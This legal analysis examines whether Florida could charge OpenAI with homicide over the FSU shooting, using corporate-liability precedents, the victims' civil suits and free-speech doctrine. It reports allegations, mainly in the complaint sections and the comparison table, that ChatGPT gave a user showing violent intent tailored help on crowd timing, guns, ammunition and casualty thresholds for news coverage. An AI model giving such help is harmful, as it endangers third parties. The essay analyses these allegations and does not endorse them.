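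OpenAI could use Toms's argument to call ChatGPT conventional too, if rival chatbots would have answered Ikner's questions the same way in April 2025. This would not be a complete defence, because a whole industry can be careless, but jurors may find it hard to call a company's conduct "gross and flagrant" when its competitors were doing the same.

Becker, Jipson and Bruce (2002) interviewed people who had worked on the case 20 years earlier and found that the prosecution had a lasting impact despite Ford's acquittal. Ford faced a fine of at most $30,000 but reportedly spent more than $1 million on its defence team, because a conviction would have encouraged other Pinto owners to sue. OpenAI has a similar reason to fight even a charge that carries a small fine.

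### SabreTech and ValuJet Flight 592

SabreTech is the closest precedent in one respect, because Florida itself charged the company with homicide. On 11 May 1996, ValuJet Flight 592 crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The plane was carrying 144 oxygen generators in its hold, taken from two other ValuJet planes that SabreTech had been servicing. Each generator could reach 500 degrees Fahrenheit if it went off. The Los Angeles Times' *Contractor Charged in Death of 110 on Valujet* (1999) reports that two mechanics had allegedly failed to fit $9.16 worth of safety caps and signed cards saying they had fitted them.

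In July 1999 the state attorney in Miami charged SabreTech with 110 counts of third-degree murder, 110 counts of manslaughter, and illegally transporting hazardous waste. She did not have to prove intent to kill, but third-degree murder required a separate felony during which the deaths occurred. Time's *The ValuJet Crash Explodes Into Criminal Charges* indicates that she relied on the unlawful transport. Uthmeier has not identified any felony that OpenAI was committing when ChatGPT answered Ikner, so only the manslaughter charges are a model for him.

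In December 2001 SabreTech pleaded no contest to a single hazardous materials charge, and prosecutors dropped all 220 counts of murder and manslaughter before a jury could consider them. SabreTech's parent company gave $250,000 each to an air safety group and the charity United Way, according to News On 6's *Victims' relatives critical of airline repair company's plea bargain in ValuJet crash* (2001). The prosecutor, Gary Winston, said there was little to gain from a trial, because SabreTech had gone out of business and would never have paid a fine. OpenAI could easily pay, so Florida would not have the same reason to settle.

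A separate federal case did reach a jury, which acquitted SabreTech of wilfully breaking the rules on hazardous materials but convicted it of recklessly causing such materials to be carried by air. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, threw out the recklessness convictions because prosecutors had based them on regulations that the statute did not cover. Only the conviction for failing to train workers remained. According to CBS News' *Fine Levied In ValuJet Crash*, the judge imposed the maximum fine of $500,000 and three years' probation.

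The federal verdict against SabreTech is mildly encouraging for Uthmeier, because the appeal was decided on the regulations and the jurors were willing to call a company reckless. But investigators in that case had false paperwork, a missing part and the names of the mechanics who signed the cards. The nearest equivalent at OpenAI would be a record certifying a safety test that nobody ran.

### Uber's self-driving car

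In March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that Uber had disabled the car's automated braking to "reduce the potential for erratic behavior" (Meyer, 2019) and was relying on the human operator on board to step in.

A year later, the Yavapai County Attorney's Office decided not to charge Uber. It had taken the case because prosecutors in Tempe's own county had a potential conflict of interest. In a letter quoted in WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019), the office said there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". Prosecutors instead charged the operator, who had been streaming a television programme and pleaded guilty in 2023, according to Just Security.

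The factual case against Uber looks stronger than the one against OpenAI. Uber had deliberately switched off a safeguard, and its software was driving the car that killed Herzberg. If that was not enough for a charge, an allegation that OpenAI failed to add a safeguard looks weak. However, one office's decision does not bind other prosecutors, and Uber had at least put a person in the car to take over. Florida's prosecutors could argue that OpenAI let ChatGPT talk to Ikner for a year with no person in a position to intervene.

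### How much warning is enough

A California case about two dogs is an example of a successful prosecution for ignoring a danger. Marjorie Knoller and her husband, Robert Noel, kept two Presa Canarios, Bane and Hera, in a San Francisco apartment. Together the dogs were too heavy for the couple to control reliably. On 26 January 2001 the dogs killed a neighbour, Diane Whipple, in the hallway.

The Supreme Court of California's *The People v. Marjorie Knoller* lists the warnings the couple had received. The dogs' previous keeper told them Hera should be shot. A vet wrote to Knoller that the animals "would be a liability in any household" and mentioned a boy who had lost an arm to large dogs. A trainer advised a choke collar. In the months before Whipple's death, the dogs were out of control or threatened people or other dogs about 30 times. Hera bit a resident, and one of the dogs bit Whipple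 herself. Knoller admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle Bane.

A jury convicted Knoller of second-degree murder and both of them of involuntary manslaughter. The trial judge ordered a new trial on the murder charge because he did not think Knoller had known that a death was highly probable. The state supreme court ordered the trial court to reconsider. It held that, under California law, Knoller needed to know that she was endangering somebody's life, "no more, and no less". A court later reinstated the murder conviction.

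Just Security's guide suggests that an AI developer might face similar liability if it received repeated, credible warnings that its model was helping to cause specific, imminent and serious harm, and still refused to add feasible safeguards. That is a sensible standard for murder, but it is probably too high a standard for manslaughter in Florida, where jurors can convict someone who "reasonably should have known". Noel's conviction is the better guide, because the jury found him guilty of manslaughter for his part in keeping the dogs, even though he was not in the building's hallway when they attacked.

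Knoller and Noel knew that these two dogs bit, but nobody had warned them that the dogs would kill Whipple that day. Similarly, prosecutors who charged OpenAI with manslaughter would not have to show that an employee knew about Ikner, and the lack of such evidence is the biggest gap in the accomplice theory. They would still have to show that OpenAI had warnings about ChatGPT in particular, rather than about chatbots in general.

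### The gunman's decision to shoot

Other people's mistakes may have contributed to the deaths in the Ford, SabreTech and Uber cases. In the Ford case, the van driver did not stop. In the SabreTech case, ValuJet and its federal regulator failed to supervise properly. Uber's operator was not watching the road. None of them meant to kill anyone. Ikner is charged with killing deliberately, which is a much greater obstacle to blaming a company.

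Florida courts first ask whether the death would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct. An accomplice can be guilty even if the crime would have succeeded without his help. If prosecutors chose manslaughter instead, they would not have to prove intent, but they would have to prove that the deaths would not have happened without OpenAI's conduct. That would be difficult because Ikner allegedly had his stepmother's gun, and he knew the campus.

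Prosecutors' best argument may be about timing. The shooting began just before lunchtime, and both men who died, Morales and Chabba, worked in campus dining. Prosecutors could argue that Ikner chose that hour because of what ChatGPT told him, and that the two men might have survived an attack at another time. They would need evidence of how he chose the hour.

Even if they had that evidence, it would not be enough. The Third District explained why in *Velazquez v. State* (1990), which Open Casebook's *The General Part* reproduces. Isaac Velazquez and Adalberto Alvarez held a drag race on a public road. After the finish, Alvarez unexpectedly turned around and raced back at about 123 miles per hour, with Velazquez behind him. Alvarez crashed through a guardrail, flew over a canal and died. The court accepted that Alvarez would not have died if Velazquez had not taken part in the race, but it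 overturned Velazquez's conviction for vehicular homicide.

The judges described two situations in which a defendant who helped bring about a death should not be guilty of causing it. In one, the death is outside any fair assessment of the danger he created. In the other, convicting him would be unjust for reasons of fairness and policy, so foreseeability alone is not enough for guilt in Florida. The judges cited an earlier case in which a passenger in a drag race grabbed the steering wheel by mistake and died in the crash. The driver was not guilty of his death, even though it was plainly within the danger of racing.

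Velazquez and the driver benefited because the dead men had joined in the recklessness, which Morales and Chabba had not. The judges said that Velazquez would have been guilty if Alvarez had hit an innocent motorist, and cited *Jacobs v. State*, in which the First District had upheld a racer's manslaughter conviction for such a death. But the racers in *Jacobs* were encouraging each other to break the law. To use that case against OpenAI, prosecutors would have to show that the company had joined Ikner in something, which would raise the problems of accomplice liability again.

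*Hodges* is closer, because the victim was a bystander. Jesse Hodges fired a pistol above and around a hostile crowd in Key West. Andre Thompson, who had picked up a gun before the first shot, dropped to the ground for safety, and his gun went off and killed his friend Creighton Miller. A jury convicted Hodges of manslaughter. The Florida Third District Court of Appeal reversed, finding it fundamentally unfair to punish him for "the independent irresponsible acts of another". It relied on a First District decision holding that criminal cases require a closer connection between conduct and result than civil ones do. A Tallahassee judge would have to follow that First District decision.

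If a stranger's accidental shot can break the chain of causation, a deliberate one would seem to break it more completely. Uthmeier could reply that Thompson acted independently, because Hodges did not know Thompson was armed and had not helped him. ChatGPT, by contrast, allegedly advised Ikner on ammunition and crowds, and his attack looks less independent the more he relied on those answers.

Michigan prosecutors have overcome this obstacle in a school shooting. In November 2021, James and Jennifer Crumbley's 15-year-old son killed four students at Oxford High School with a gun James had bought four days earlier. The Michigan Court of Appeals' *People of the State of Michigan v James Robert Crumbley* (2023) recounts that on the morning of the shooting the school showed the parents a worksheet on which their son had drawn a gun and a bleeding body and written "Blood everywhere". A counsellor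 urged them to get him help that day, but they said they had to go back to work, and he stayed at school with the gun in his backpack.

The judges allowed the manslaughter charges to go to trial. They upheld a finding that the son's decision to shoot did not break the chain of causation, because it was "foreseeable based on an objective standard of reasonableness" (quoted in Court TV's *Parents of Oxford school shooter to stand trial*). Juries convicted both parents in 2024.

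The son's journal mentioned plans for a school shooting on every written page, and he had texted a friend about hearing voices. His parents knew about the journal and had access to the texts, but prosecutors had no evidence that they had read either. In a separate opinion for the Michigan Court of Appeals (2023), Judge Michael Riordan emphasised the drawing, which the parents had seen. Ikner's chats, stored on OpenAI's servers, are more like the journal than the drawing unless somebody at the company read them before the attack.

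*Crumbley* does not bind Florida judges, and even in Michigan it has limits. In another manslaughter case, the Michigan Court of Appeals (2024) held that a defendant could not reasonably have foreseen another man's intentional shooting.

Florida prosecutors had less success after the 2018 massacre at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School in Parkland. They charged Scot Peterson, the sheriff's deputy assigned to the school, with child neglect and three counts of culpable negligence for failing to confront the gunman. Education Week's *Parkland Officer Found Not Guilty in Case That Shed Light on Police* (2023) reports that jurors acquitted him after three days of deliberation. Peterson said afterwards, "The only person to blame was that monster." Peterson gave the gunman no help, so his acquittal doesn't answer the question about ChatGPT, but OpenAI's lawyers would probably also tell a Florida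 jury that only the gunman was to blame.

### The documents prosecutors would need

Matthew Tokson told AFP that OpenAI could "in theory" be liable even without internal documents about the risks, but said, "I think that'd be difficult." The older cases support him. Cosentino lost the Ford case after the judge excluded documents he was relying on, while federal prosecutors in the SabreTech case had the signed work cards and California's prosecutors had Knoller's own letters.

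Uthmeier would need documents about the model that Ikner was using in April 2025. OpenAI changes its models often, so a bad test result for a later version would prove little. The documents would have to show that:

- before 17 April 2025, somebody had found that this model would answer questions about guns, ammunition and crowds even when the user's earlier messages pointed to violence;
- the finding reached people with the authority to change the model or withdraw it;
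- those people understood, or plainly should have understood, that death or serious injury was likely, and not merely one of the many things that can go wrong with a chatbot;
- they had a workable fix and rejected or postponed it, perhaps to save money or to release the model sooner;
- the fix would probably have prevented these deaths.

The last item is the hardest to prove with a company's own documents. Suppose a test in January 2025 had exposed the problem, and a manager had put off the repair until summer to meet a release date. That delay might well be culpable negligence. But if the repair would only have made ChatGPT refuse to discuss ammunition, Ikner could have found the information elsewhere and still gone to the Student Union when he did. Prosecutors would have a much better case if the repair would have alerted a person at OpenAI while there was still time to call the police.

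## OpenAI's defence that the answers were factual and public: the civil suits

OpenAI's main public defence is that Ikner could have found the same information without ChatGPT. In a May 2026 email that Martin quotes, its spokesman Drew Pusateri wrote that ChatGPT "provided factual responses to questions" with information widely available from public sources online, and that it "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity". OpenAI also says that after the shooting it found an account it believed to be Ikner's and passed the information to the police. LegalReader's *Family of FSU Shooting Victim Files Lawsuit Against OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026) quotes a longer version of the statement, which includes "We continue to cooperate with authorities."

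No criminal court has considered this defence, because nobody has charged OpenAI. Civil courts will consider it first. A widow and at least three survivors have sued OpenAI in federal court in Tallahassee, and the state has sued it in state court.

### What the victims allege

Vandana Joshi, Tiru Chabba's widow, is suing OpenAI for negligence, gross negligence and defective design, and is suing Ikner for battery, according to News From The States. Outside the courthouse, one of the family's lawyers called ChatGPT Ikner's "co-conspirator".

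Her *Complaint* (2026) is the fullest public account of the chats, because it quotes several answers at length. It says Ikner repeatedly told ChatGPT that he was lonely and that women rejected him. He asked many questions about suicide, and ChatGPT twice gave him its standard helpline referral. In the month before the attack, he discussed earlier school shootings, including one at FSU in 2014. He uploaded photographs of his stepmother's guns, and ChatGPT identified them and explained how they worked.

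When he asked what time the Student Union was busiest, ChatGPT gave weekday lunchtimes, "typically between 11:30 a.m. and 1:30 p.m.", and added that Friday evenings were also busy. When he asked how many deaths would bring national coverage, it wrote that there was no official threshold, but gave a rough number and described circumstances in which fewer would be enough. On the day of the attack, he asked how the country would react to a mass shooting at FSU, and then what would happen to the gunman.

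None of the quoted answers urges Ikner to attack anyone, which supports Pusateri's claim about encouragement. Joshi alleges that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" Ikner's delusions and helped convince him that change can require violence. Such exchanges would be much more damaging, but her lawyers describe them without quoting them. The lawyers also acknowledge that ChatGPT advised him to see a therapist.

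The last few minutes before the shooting matter a great deal because, under the First District's decision in Denise Williams's case, a prosecutor's case is stronger when the help was given as the crime unfolded. Joshi alleges that just before noon Ikner parked beside the Student Union and used ChatGPT to learn how to load and operate a shotgun. She says the shotgun then failed to fire, and he went back to the car for a Glock pistol, which he used to kill both men. In the state's version, ChatGPT explained the Glock minutes before the attack. Prosecutors have the logs and should know which account is right. If Joshi's is, the help ChatGPT gave closest to the killings was with the shotgun, which injured no one.

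Elizabeth Mall, a bystander injured in the shooting, sued on 14 July. Her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), which also names Sam Altman as a defendant, puts more weight on how ChatGPT interacts with users. She blames its sycophancy, or tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and its ability to remember earlier chats. She also alleges that without ChatGPT Ikner "would have been unable to carry out" the attack, which is hard to believe because he was a student who knew the campus and had his stepmother's guns.

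Madison Askins has filed her own *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* against the same defendants. Reese Gourley sued OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies in August, as Sutton (2026) reported in *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*. She is from Pennsylvania and was hurt in the shooting, according to DeBois (2026) in *Victim of FSU mass shooting sues ChatGPT for role in crime*.

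Some of the plaintiffs' evidence of OpenAI's carelessness concerns releases that came after the shooting or just before it. Both Joshi and Mall cite an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models, which OpenAI withdrew because it flattered users too much. The update came out on 25 April 2025, eight days after the shooting, so it cannot have affected Ikner. Joshi also alleges that OpenAI rushed the testing of two other models, o3 and o4-mini, but these came out the day before the attack, when Ikner had already been using ChatGPT for months. These examples may show how OpenAI tended to behave, but they reveal little about the answers Ikner received.

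### What the state alleges

The state's suit of 1 June covers much more than the shooting. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports ten claims, including deceptive trade practices, negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation, strict liability (which makes a company pay for a defective product without proof of carelessness) and public nuisance (roughly, endangering the public at large). Uthmeier wants damages, an order making OpenAI give up its gains, and civil penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. Much of the case concerns children. One allegation, reported by Breckenridge, is that ChatGPT collected personal information from children under 13 without verifying their ages.

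The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) devotes only a few paragraphs to FSU. In it, Uthmeier's lawyers allege that mass shooters "have been aided and abetted in deadly rampages" because of OpenAI's misrepresentations and its "careless introduction" of ChatGPT. "Aided and abetted" is the language of section 777.011, but carelessness does not make anyone an accomplice to murder. The lawyers also accuse Altman of "reckless and willful conduct" and "utter disregard for the risk to human life", which is close to Florida's jury instruction on culpable negligence, which requires "an utter disregard for the safety of others". The state's civil case reads more like an accusation of manslaughter than like the charge of principal in first-degree murder that Uthmeier described in April.

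Uthmeier's civil lawyers took most of their quotations from Joshi's complaint, which they cited in their footnotes, so the state's account does not independently confirm hers. His prosecutors had already reviewed the logs by April, but the civil lawyers may have wanted to keep evidence from the criminal cases out of a public filing.

The federal judge who sent the suit back to state court held, according to Mealey's, that claims under Florida's consumer protection law do not become federal claims just because they rely on a violation of federal law. A state judge in Highlands County and federal judges in Tallahassee could therefore reach different conclusions about the same defence.

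Uthmeier has requested a temporary injunction that would halt new models until OpenAI adds more safety measures, according to Kveglis (2026), in *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*. No court appears to have granted it by early December. A Florida judge ordinarily decides such a request by asking whether the state is likely to win its case and whether waiting would cause harm that money cannot repair. A ruling might therefore be the first in which a judge assesses the evidence that ChatGPT is dangerous, although it would concern the danger from future models rather than the one Ikner used.

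### OpenAI's motions to dismiss

OpenAI wants the federal judges to dismiss the victims' suits before trial. In September it argued that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That motion was probably aimed at Joshi's suit. In October it asked them to dismiss three more suits, presumably Mall's, Askins's and Gourley's. Its arguments included that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. No ruling on either set of motions seems to have been reported by early December.

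The claim that OpenAI could not have known is stronger than a defence to a murder charge requires. It would be enough that OpenAI did not know, because nobody can consciously intend to help a crime he doesn't know about. OpenAI does have to defend the stronger claim against a manslaughter charge, because jurors can convict someone who "reasonably should have known" of the danger.

Mall answers this defence by quoting OpenAI's website in her *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*. OpenAI wrote that it routes the conversations of users who are planning to harm others to "a small team trained on our usage policies", which can ban accounts, and that it may refer imminent threats to the police. Mall can argue that if OpenAI could detect such users, it could have detected Ikner. But OpenAI published this description in August 2025, four months after the shooting, so it does not establish what the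 company could detect in April. In the same post, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". That admission would help a manslaughter prosecutor if somebody at OpenAI had known of the problem before the attack.

The argument about a duty to warn would also matter in a criminal court if prosecutors accused OpenAI of failing to act. Florida does not generally require people to protect others from a stranger's crimes, but it does impose a duty of care on those whose own conduct creates a foreseeable risk. OpenAI will therefore want the judges to focus on its failure to report Ikner, while the plaintiffs will want them to focus on the answers it gave him. Joshi also argues that OpenAI took on a duty to the public by promising that its technology would benefit "all of humanity", but a mission statement is weak support for a legal duty.

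If the judges find no duty to warn, OpenAI will be difficult to prosecute for not calling the police. Uthmeier could still bring a charge based on the answers themselves.

Joshi's lawyers point out that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a product on its website, but that marketing does not settle whether it is a product in law. A May 2025 ruling by Judge Anne Conway, who sits in another federal district in Florida, is a more useful guide. She refused to dismiss tort claims, including product liability claims, against the developers of the chatbot app Character.AI, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). She treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in the app itself, but not where they concerned the ideas expressed in it. Under that distinction, Joshi's claim that ChatGPT had no working alarm would do better than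 a claim about what it told Ikner.

A murder prosecutor would have little interest in whether ChatGPT is a product, but OpenAI's position that it isn't one could be awkward in a criminal court. If customers don't take ChatGPT away and use it as a product, it is presumably a service that OpenAI performs for them, which would make it easier to treat each answer as OpenAI's own act. The gun makers that Mexico sued could point out that they had sold the weapons long before any crime, but ChatGPT was still running on OpenAI's systems when Ikner asked about the shotgun.

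OpenAI also cites free speech as a defence, but Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that Joshi rejects it. Her lawyers expect OpenAI to claim federal immunity under Section 230 as well.

### Does the defence answer a charge of aiding murder?

A person can be an accomplice even if the information he provides is accurate. John Connolly told Bulger and Flemmi the truth about the FBI's interest in John Callahan, and false information would have been less useful to them. An accomplice isn't excused if the information is public either, because his help need not have been necessary to the crime. A man who knowingly drives a robber to a bank is guilty even if the robber could have taken a bus.

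Public availability does matter to intent. Connolly had no innocent reason to tell gangsters about an FBI inquiry, so the leak was evidence of what he wanted. Telling a student when the Student Union is busy is not evidence of what the speaker wants, and OpenAI can add that its software would have told anyone the same thing. Availability could also help OpenAI dispute causation if it were charged with manslaughter.

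If Pusateri is right that ChatGPT encouraged nothing illegal, the state's arguments that OpenAI "counselled" or "abetted" the murders become very weak. The state could still rely on "aids", because the jury instruction lists "assist" separately from "encourage", and a person who intends to help a killer can assist him without encouraging him.

OpenAI's cooperation with the police has the least legal weight, because it came after the shooting and reporting a completed crime does not undo it. It is some evidence that OpenAI did not side with the gunman, but almost any company would have cooperated after the shooting became news.

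The defence doesn't settle whether the answers helped Ikner. Joshi's *Complaint* alleges that he reached a campus parking garage at about 11:00 and stayed there for nearly an hour before driving to the Student Union. ChatGPT had told him that the lunchtime rush began at 11:30. The wait is some evidence, though not strong, that he used that answer to time the attack.

So the defence is weak on conduct but strong on intent, which helps OpenAI because intent is already the biggest gap in the state's case.

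### A search engine and a human expert

Joshi's lawyers argue that OpenAI designed ChatGPT "to operate more complexly than simple internet searches". The table below roughly compares the answers in her *Complaint* with what an ordinary search would have found in April 2025. The search results in the middle column are estimates.

| What Ikner wanted to know | What a web search would probably have given him | What ChatGPT gave him |
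|---|---|---|
| When the Student Union was busiest | Opening hours, event listings and perhaps a chart of busy times | One range of hours, plus an evening he had not asked about |
| Which guns he had photographed and how they worked | Similar images, manufacturers' manuals and videos | The names of the guns and an explanation of those models |
| Whether pistol ammunition would work in a shotgun | Warnings on gun forums | A warning, followed by information about a "niche" conversion product |
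| How many deaths attract national coverage | News reports, research on coverage and the FBI's definition of a mass killing | A rough threshold, with factors that would lower it |
| How the country would react to a shooting at FSU | Reports of earlier shootings | A prediction about FSU in particular |

The first two rows fit OpenAI's description fairly well. ChatGPT saved Ikner some time, but a patient person could have collected the same facts with a browser. By April 2025, Google was also putting AI-written summaries above many of its search results.

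The answer about media coverage fits OpenAI's description of the answers as factual and public worst. ChatGPT wrote that no official threshold existed, so instead of repeating a published fact, it formed a new estimate from public information about how news organisations behave. It gave that estimate to a man who had asked how many people would have to die. The ammunition answer is also troubling because ChatGPT went beyond the question without asking why anyone would want such a product.

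The plaintiffs have a good reply to OpenAI. A single answer tailored to a particular gun or building is more useful than scattered facts, and ChatGPT gave such answers. The plaintiffs add that Ikner had shown plenty of signs of danger by the time he asked about the crowds. Joshi says the chats, taken together, would have led "any thinking human" to see an imminent plan.

Whether ChatGPT could consider them together depends partly on how its memory worked. The Florida Attorney General alleges that in 2024 OpenAI introduced a memory feature, on by default, that let ChatGPT refer to past conversations. According to Joshi, ChatGPT mentioned days before the shooting that Ikner had recently become a Christian, so it evidently retained some details between chats. But that doesn't mean everything he had typed about guns, suicide and school shootings was available when he asked about the crowds. In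 its August 2025 post, OpenAI said it was still "researching ways to ensure robust behavior across multiple conversations".

The plaintiffs' case is also in tension with Uthmeier's. Joshi's lawyers complain several times that ChatGPT failed to "connect the dots", meaning that it combined public facts for Ikner but never combined what it had learned about him. That is a sensible complaint about a defective product and may well win damages, but it describes an accomplice poorly. A "co-conspirator" that has not noticed a plot hasn't agreed to it, so the family's lawyers cannot easily prove both that ChatGPT missed the plan and that it joined in.

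If a firearms instructor had seen Ikner's photographs, listened to him talk about Columbine and then helped him with ammunition, jurors might infer guilty intent from the instructor's failure to ask why or to stop, because he was capable of understanding what he heard. When ChatGPT fails to ask, the reason is how OpenAI chose to have it decide when to question a user or refuse, and those choices applied to hundreds of millions of people. The choices could be reckless, but it is much harder to infer from them that OpenAI wanted one particular user to succeed.

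### What a civil ruling could settle for a prosecutor

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a valid claim. A ruling that lets Joshi's suit proceed therefore would not establish that ChatGPT helped Ikner. A dismissal because ChatGPT isn't a product would have no bearing on a murder charge, but a dismissal because OpenAI could not have foreseen the attack, even on Joshi's version of events, would hurt any criminal charge and could be particularly damaging to a manslaughter case.

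A verdict for the victims would not establish a crime, because they can win by proving negligence to the lower civil standard. A verdict for OpenAI would not bind Florida's prosecutors, because the state is not a party to the victims' suits. Losing its own civil suit might cause the state more difficulty, because OpenAI could argue that the state should not be allowed to retry, under the higher criminal standard, a point it had failed to prove under the civil one.

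The civil suits may help prosecutors more through the evidence they produce than through any ruling. If the suits go forward, the plaintiffs can question OpenAI's employees under oath and demand emails and safety tests not listed in Uthmeier's published subpoenas.

OpenAI's lawyers know this too, and could ask the civil courts to pause the suits until the criminal investigation ends. The state, Mall and Askins have sued Altman personally, and he could refuse to answer questions that might incriminate him. OpenAI could not, because the constitutional right to remain silent does not protect companies.

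## Whether the answers are protected speech: the Hit Man manual case

OpenAI's free-speech defence in Vandana Joshi's suit would also matter in a criminal case, because the First Amendment limits a state's power to punish speech as well as its power to make a company pay damages for it. No judge appears to have ruled on the defence by early December 2026. To defeat a murder charge with it, OpenAI would have to show that ChatGPT's answers to Ikner were speech and that the First Amendment protects that kind of speech even when it helps a killer.

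### Whether a chatbot's words are speech

The best-known ruling on whether chatbots produce speech is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which Judge Anne Conway let product claims against Character.AI go ahead. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old Florida boy, had grown attached to a chatbot that played the *Game of Thrones* character Daenerys Targaryen, and died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred all her claims.

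Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends* (2025) summarises Garcia's answer that the First Amendment protects speech but not predictive text, and that text this harmful would be unprotected even if it were speech. Her lawyers also argued that words without a human speaker are not speech, citing an old appeal about Blackie, a talking cat whose owners took money from passers-by in Augusta, Georgia. The National Constitution Center recounts that the judges joked that the owners could not claim free speech on Blackie's behalf because he "can clearly speak for himself". The Eleventh Circuit decided that case, so federal judges in Florida can't ignore it, but the joke is weak support for a rule about software that people build and run.

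In May 2025, Conway ruled that "at this stage" she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". Courthouse News reported that she had said large language models are not speech, which is a stronger claim. She thought the defendants had listed other protected media, such as video games, without explaining how a chatbot resembles them. She still let Character Technologies rely on its users' First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's words.

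The law professor Eric Goldman thought the ruling was plainly wrong. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, he wrote that stringing words together is what speech means, and that the only real puzzle is who the speaker is. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, took up that question when it urged Conway to allow an immediate appeal. FIRE (2025) argued that developers and users both express themselves through the software, because developers choose the training material and adjust the model until it writes the kind of thing they want, and users steer it with their questions. It pointed out that nobody in the case had claimed that the chatbot had rights of its own.

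FIRE also warned that if a chatbot's output were not speech, a government could forbid chatbots to criticise officials. Under that view, defamation suits over chatbot output would make no sense, since only speech can defame anyone.

Matthew Bergman, one of the lawyers for families suing Character.AI, takes the opposite view in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). He calls the technology "purely a process of statistical correlation" and says that once a developer has set some rough limits, the chatbot operates on its own. That may describe a companion chatbot role-playing a romance, where no one at the company chose the words. His argument is less persuasive for ChatGPT's answers about ammunition, which gave information in ordinary English to a man who had asked for it.

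Uthmeier would have particular trouble arguing that the answers were not speech. His complaint is that ChatGPT gave "significant advice", and nobody can advise a murderer without communicating something to him. Section 777.011, Florida's statute on principals, would apply to OpenAI because of what the answers told Ikner, which weakens any argument that the statute punishes conduct and affects speech only incidentally. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), a case about teaching and advising terrorist groups, the Supreme Court said that a law applied because of what someone communicates needs serious First Amendment scrutiny, although it upheld the law. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold, 2026) also argues that AI output is speech and not conduct, and that letting officials decide what a chatbot may say would be worse.

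A court will probably accept that the answers were speech. It will be harder to decide whose speech they were, and each possibility has a drawback for OpenAI.

If the answers were OpenAI's own speech, as FIRE's account suggests, the company has the full rights of a publisher, but it can no longer argue that ChatGPT acted alone. FIRE quotes an Illinois ruling in favor of video-game companies, which said their algorithms "generated words and images its human creators intended". A Florida prosecutor could quote that to a jury, and it would help establish that OpenAI committed the act. It wouldn't prove the charge, because intending software to answer questions about guns is very different from intending that anyone be shot.

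OpenAI could rely on its users' right to receive information, as Character Technologies did. Goldman suspects that Character Technologies focused on its listeners to avoid having to say who was speaking. He was uneasy about celebrating the right to receive information when the listener was a boy who allegedly became addicted and harmed himself. In the Tallahassee case, the listener was allegedly about to kill people. OpenAI would do better to focus on its other users, such as hunters, novelists and students who want to avoid the lunch queue, because they would get fewer answers if the company had to treat each question as possible evidence of a planned murder.

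Conway's order never reached a higher court. In July 2025 she refused to certify it for an immediate appeal, and on 7 January 2026 the parties announced a settlement (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). The order expresses one trial judge's provisional doubt and does not bind the federal judges in Tallahassee or a state judge hearing a criminal case. No appeals court seems to have settled the point since.

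Even a clear ruling that chatbots produce speech would settle less than either side in *Garcia* implied, because some speech is still a crime. People can go to prison for writing blackmail letters, for example. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor at George Washington University, told Bloomberg Government that calling something speech "doesn't mean it's not also incitement or threats".

### Incitement, and speech that is part of a crime

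Incitement is the most famous exception to free speech. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had talked at a rally about taking revenge on the president, Congress and the courts. The justices held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if he aims to produce lawless action right away and is likely to succeed.

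Timing might not be a problem for prosecutors under this test, since Joshi alleges that ChatGPT explained a shotgun to Ikner minutes before the shooting. But the answers made public so far, such as "Weekday lunchtimes are busiest," contain no advocacy.

Speech can be unprotected even if it is not incitement, though OpenAI could argue otherwise about the answers. A bank clerk who privately gives a burglar the combination of the safe isn't urging him to steal, because the burglar has already made up his mind, yet no court would protect the clerk. *Brandenburg* protects people who argue for bad ideas in public, so it does not fit cases where someone supplies facts to a criminal.

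Courts treat the clerk's speech under another exception, for speech integral to a crime. The Supreme Court usually starts with *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union picketed an ice company to make it stop selling to non-union pedlars. The agreement the union wanted would have broken Missouri's competition law, and the Court held that using words and placards did not exempt the picketers from the law. Conspiracy, solicitation and much of accomplice liability rest on the same idea.

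*United States v. Hansen* (2023) shows how the exception applies to helping someone break the law. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from more than 450 non-citizens by promising them citizenship through "adult adoption", a route that did not exist. He was convicted of fraud and of violating a federal law against encouraging or inducing people to live in the country illegally. Read literally, that law could cover a grandmother who tells her undocumented grandson that she hopes he stays. Hansen argued that it threatened so much innocent speech that no one should be convicted under it.

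The Court upheld the law by seven votes to two, reading it narrowly. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that "encourages or induces" has a specialised meaning in criminal law, close to soliciting or facilitating, and that facilitating a crime requires an intent to bring it about. The law therefore does not cover the grandmother example. Barrett also wrote that speech intended to bring about a particular unlawful act "has no social value" and is unprotected.

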